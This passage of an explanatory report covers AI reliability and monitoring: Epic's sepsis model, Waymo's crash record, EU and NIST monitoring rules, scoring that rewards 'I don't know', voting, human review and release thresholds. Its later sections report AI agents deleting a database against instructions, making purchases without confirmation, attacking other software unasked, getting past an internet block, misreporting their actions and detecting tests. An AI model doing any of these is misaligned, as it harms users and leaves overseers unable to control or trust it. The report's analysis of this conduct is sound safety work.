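In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed these problems and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. The 2026 study compared both versions across 227,091 hospital visits.

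| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUROC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time the results supported Epic's figures, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. It still raises many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours.

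The AUROC also doesn't show differences that matter to a hospital. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest there means catching about 42% of the total.

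The researchers in this study did not measure whether the alerts save lives. All four sites had adjusted the model locally, so the results may not apply to a hospital that doesn't. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes data on its crashes and mileage and compares them with those of human drivers. The latest data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

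| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. It also assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

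The result for serious injuries is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. If 3 is the observed count, the 95% interval for the expected count is 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

Outsiders had long wanted someone other than Waymo to analyze its safety record. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defended that record but reported the concession that independent work would be more credible. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, has since done some. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes.

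Deciding which crashes a person would report takes judgement. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar written rule and classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If IIHS's count of Waymo's driverless crashes had been higher by the same proportion, its 68% reduction would have been about 60%.

The two analyses give very different figures for some cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, its largest reduction in any city for that outcome, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. In Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found a rate of police-reportable crashes 4% higher than for human drivers, though from a relatively small sample. The analyses cover different outcomes and periods, so both could be right. Waymo's weighting by district may also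 raise the human crash rate in San Francisco. A single percentage for Waymo's safety is therefore unclear without the outcome it refers to.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects researchers' objections to the comparison. One is that the cars drive mostly on city streets with low speed limits. Waymo largely addresses this by excluding freeways from the human figures, but its record therefore provides no evidence about freeway safety. This matters because California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the country.

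The average for human drivers also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Car age seems to matter little to the comparison. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. Waymo says it cannot make the same comparison with sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

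Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that robotaxis drive about half their miles empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Jang estimated how much this could matter using crashes of all companies' driverless cars. Someone was injured in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless share to 44%, which closed 42% of the gap. These figures are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, so they can't be applied directly to Waymo's 82%. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off its own cars' airbags were 95% less frequent than for human drivers.

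Koopman also wants companies to restart the mileage count after major software updates, because Waymo's total combines many versions. A version that drove 10 million miles and was no safer than people would be expected to have about 2 serious-injury crashes, and would have a 12% chance of having none. It would be expected to have about 38 crashes causing injuries of any severity, compared with about 7 at Waymo's usual rate, a difference that is easy to detect. Waymo could therefore use that mileage to compare each major version with human drivers on injury crashes overall, but not on serious-injury crashes.

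Crash rates miss some failures. If a car passes a school bus without hitting a child, the mile still counts as safe. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

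Both Waymo and its critics accept that the data cannot show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles was a worse rate than the national average of one death per 80 million. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. The two rates also count crashes differently, because a two-car crash that kills one person adds one death to the national total but would count against both cars in a calculation like Raifman's. Two crashes are also too few to establish a reliable rate. The national rate implies 1.6 deaths over that distance, and a count of two is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 85% below the national rate to more than four times the national rate. Koopman thinks a clear answer would take about 2 billion miles.

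Outsiders cannot calculate even a basic crash rate for robotaxi companies other than Waymo. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that US regulators have required crash reports since 2021 but not mileage, which Waymo supplies voluntarily. IIHS wants mileage reports to be compulsory. Jang's method compares the mix of crash types, so it does not need mileage, but it cannot show who crashes more often. The crash reports are also easy to misread. They record 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Companies tow any robotaxi that cannot resume driving itself, so the difference does not show that robotaxis suffer worse damage.

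### Monitoring duties in law and guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs.

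Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written monitoring plan, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or prescribes a statistical method. A provider could truthfully state an AUROC from three of its own sites, as Epic did, and the figure could still be wrong for most customers. The monitoring duty is more likely to expose such an error, provided customers share their results.

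These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a study of the problem but no binding rules. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a literature review and three workshops with practitioners. The report divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts (*NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems*, 2026). It identifies gaps and open questions in each, and quotes practitioners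 who repeatedly asked for guidance on which methods to use.

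## What robustness asks of developers

A developer whose system fails too often in use has options besides raising its accuracy. The developer can train the system to output "I don't know", combine the answers of several systems by vote, collect more varied data, pay people to check the outputs, or decide not to release the system.

### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

When a researcher asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring benchmarks encourages such guesses. If only correct answers score a point, a guess has some chance of scoring and "I don't know" has none. A developer who tunes a model for the highest score will therefore end up with one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular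 benchmarks the paper reviews score answers as simply right or wrong, and the tenth gives only partial credit for "I don't know".

They propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a model has a probability c of being right, then

expected score for answering = c − (1 − c) × penalty

"I don't know" still scores 0. For answering to be worthwhile only when c is above a threshold t, the expected score must be exactly 0 at c = t. That gives t = (1 − t) × penalty, so

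penalty = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which does not match its formula.) The expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for a model with 80% confidence and −0.2 points for one with 70% confidence.

Suppose two models each have a 95% chance of answering correctly on 60 of 100 questions and a 25% chance on the other 40. One model answers all 100 questions, and the other answers only the first 60.

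| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right-or-wrong score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 67 | 33 | 0 | 67 | −32 |
| Answers when confident | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

The usual scoring puts the first model ten points ahead, although it makes eleven times as many mistakes.

Earlier researchers had also tried penalties for wrong answers, mostly in separate tests of hallucination, in which a model states plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues want to add penalties to the mainstream benchmarks, because a developer who makes a model more cautious for one test loses points on all the others. They also want each question to include its confidence threshold. A model given the threshold can adjust its answers to it, so the same model can score highest at every threshold.

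A company can work out a threshold from its own costs. The accounts department, which loses $200 on each undetected error, should accept an invoice reading without a check only if the system's confidence is at least 99.5%. This threshold corresponds to a penalty of 199 points. Kalai and colleagues think it impractical for a benchmark to match real harms this closely, because the harms differ between uses.

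The incentive to guess is clear, but the paper does not measure how much less models would guess if leaderboards changed. The penalty helps only if a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and in the Princeton experiment this ability had not improved on GAIA. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another source of the problem. Many developers train models to produce answers that human raters prefer, and raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, which new benchmark scoring would not change.

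### Voting and shared errors

If three systems each get a yes-or-no question right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but language models learn from much of the same web text and are likely to share some mistakes. The table assumes that all three systems fail together on certain questions and that their other errors are independent.

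| Share of each system's errors common to all three | Accuracy of the majority | Error rate when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| Half | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Four fifths | 91.9% | 8.5% |

The last column matters to a company whose staff review only the questions on which the systems disagree. If the systems' errors were independent, they would disagree on 27% of questions, and staff could safely ignore the rest. If all three systems share half their errors, one in 17 of the unanimous answers is wrong, and staff don't review those answers.

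Running the same model several times is the cheapest kind of voting, but the runs share many errors. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, so voting among its attempts could not have corrected those failures. Models from different companies may share fewer errors. A developer can check this by running three of them on a few hundred labelled items and counting how many items all three get wrong. If each model were 90% accurate and their errors were independent, all three would fail on about one item in 1,000, so five in 100 would be a clear warning that their errors overlap.

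Three systems also cost about three times as much to run as one. And agents that act on the world can't each do the task, because a customer owed one refund, for example, would get three. They have to vote on a proposed action before one of them carries it out.

### More varied training data

For image models, larger and more varied training data improved robustness more than any other method, though only slightly. Kalai and colleagues identify a limit to what more data can do for language models. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from its training text. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in that text is a good estimate of how much is missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. More text will repeat some of those birthdays, but it will also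 add new people whose birthdays appear only once. Training the model to say "I don't know" can prevent these errors even where more data cannot.

In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It describes improvements ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Because OpenAI made these changes together, the comparison does not show how much the data contributed. The case for new data is stronger when a developer knows which conditions cause failures and can collect examples of them, such as recordings of British speakers for a speech recogniser trained on few of them.

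### Human review and autonomy

If people check a system's work before it takes effect, the failures that remain are

failure rate after review = system's failure rate × (1 − share of failures that reviewers catch)

If an office can tolerate uncaught failures in 1% of tasks, an agent whose work nobody reviews can fail on at most 1% of them. If reviewers catch half of the failures, the agent can fail on 2% of tasks, and if they catch 90%, it can fail on 10%.

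For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues recommend that developers require more reliability from agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, they write, but would be unacceptable working alone. They think human review explains why coding assistants spread so widely despite being unreliable. Their examples of failures include an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

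Review works only if the reviewers can recognise a mistake. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, but the participants in the British trial of medical chatbots picked out the right conditions barely better than chance, and the Kenyan clinical officers often left good advice unused. Developers who treated such people as a safeguard would be assuming that they catch enough errors, which nobody had measured. Developers can measure this by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers find.

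Reviewing an agent's work also takes time, about 83 hours for 1,000 tasks at five minutes each. An office could save most of that time by checking only the 200 tasks on which the agent was least confident. If the agent fails on 100 of the 1,000 tasks, those 200 will include all the failures if its confidence perfectly separates failures from successes, but only about 20 if its confidence is uninformative. Better discrimination between the two can therefore save more reviewing time than a small gain in accuracy.

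Reviewers also depend on the agent's account of what it did, at least when they don't have time to read a full log. If that account leaves out an unauthorised step, the review is much less useful.

### Deciding whether to release

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before moving from an isolated trial to live work. They take the idea from industries with much stricter limits. The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without such an error, so the regulator also requires flight-critical software to behave the same way every time.

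AI companies set their own limits. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported which actions it had taken.

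The model had also improved by becoming less likely to slacken when a task got difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. That seems plausible, because a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but sometimes the obstacle is a restriction it ought to respect. A benchmark that records only whether the task was finished would reward persistence even when the model had ignored such a restriction.

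OpenAI had handled the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, differently. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed that release for extra safety tests because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. It then released the model but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Restricting access makes sense when the main danger is what some users might ask for, but it does little about a model that goes beyond its instructions during ordinary work.

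A release threshold also depends on the choice of test. For the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI based a test on an incident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the limits set for it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different test in simulated computer networks, counting how often a model completed an attack on other people's software without being asked to. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the results.

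| Share of runs in which the model overstepped | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's test | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The tests rank the two models in opposite orders. AISI ran its test without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the models may have behaved differently because they recognised a simulation, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. Still, Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. A developer who had set a threshold only on the first test would have concluded that the problem was solved. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

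OpenAI kept part of the 6.1 generation, and in late October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after the Astra decision. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems in September, before the Astra decision became public, because a different model had got round a block on internet access. It resumed training only after cutting those systems off from the internet.

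GPT-6.2 has a mixed record on the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. GPT-6.2 may still report its work far more honestly than GPT-6.1 did, since OpenAI compared it with GPT-6. But neither Jain's remarks nor the findings Mowshowitz quotes include a numerical threshold, so readers cannot tell from them whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether OpenAI changed the standard. Publishing a threshold before the tests would have made this clear.

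The decision does show that a company under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes hold back a capable model because it is unreliable. How often companies release similarly unreliable models is unknown.

### Objections to shifting effort

Making a system more capable may be the cheapest way to make it reliable. In the Princeton data, more accurate agents were usually more reliable, and some failures disappear with a better model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The company's reasoning model, R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably. A developer who had paid for a voting system or reviewers to catch V3's miscounts would have wasted the money.

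Overstepping is a different kind of failure, because a model can identify a limit and still exceed it. In AISI's simulations, the share of runs with a completed attack rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 6.3% and then 29.2% for its successors, although AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. Some of the rise may be due to weaker models attempting attacks they couldn't complete. Even so, greater capability increased the harm that models could do by exceeding their limits. Waiting for a better model is therefore risky when the present one oversteps, though it is reasonable when the present one can't do the task.

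Developers could also learn to game reliability scores, as they did with accuracy. This would be easy, because an agent that fails every task gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Publishing accuracy next to reliability exposes the crudest tricks. Rabanser and colleagues warn that raising the scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. They also recommend benchmarks that generate new conditions for every round, with different field names, data formats and tool faults, so that developers cannot prepare for a fixed set. This would not help if a model detects a test and behaves better during it, and OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra detects tests than it did for GPT-6 Astra. Replaying real conversations addresses this problem better, because models can hardly distinguish them from live use.

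Some methods for robustness lower ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training made image classifiers worse even on shifted data, so most users would have been worse off with it. The cautious model in the table above also scores ten points lower on the usual measure, but its users lose only 40 guesses, 30 of which were wrong. Whether a fall in accuracy matters depends on which answers the system no longer gets right, and a developer can find out by comparing both versions on its own users' requests. Consistency can have drawbacks too. Rabanser and colleagues note that a model may need some randomness to reach its highest accuracy, and that a brainstorming tool that always offers the same ideas is a poor one. They advise users to leave out or reweight any measure that conflicts with the purpose of the product.

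If developers moved all their effort from benchmarks to monitoring, customers would know less than they do now, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Public benchmarks, for all their faults, let outsiders compare models. Buyers cannot use companies' monitoring data to choose between products, because the data are private and two companies may count failures differently.

One response is to measure reliability in the public tests. Kalai and colleagues' thresholds could be added to existing benchmarks with a line of instructions and a new scoring rule. Measuring consistency and robustness costs much more. The Princeton protocol uses repeated, reworded and disrupted runs, so it needs at least twelve attempts at every task. GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness cost $26,000, and twelve runs at that price would cost over $300,000 for one model. Few academic groups could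 pay that for every release, though the companies could.

Outside testers can also examine a model before its release and publish their findings, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. Others can compare these results, which they can't do with a company's logs. AISI found overstepping in GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI's own test of scope had found none.
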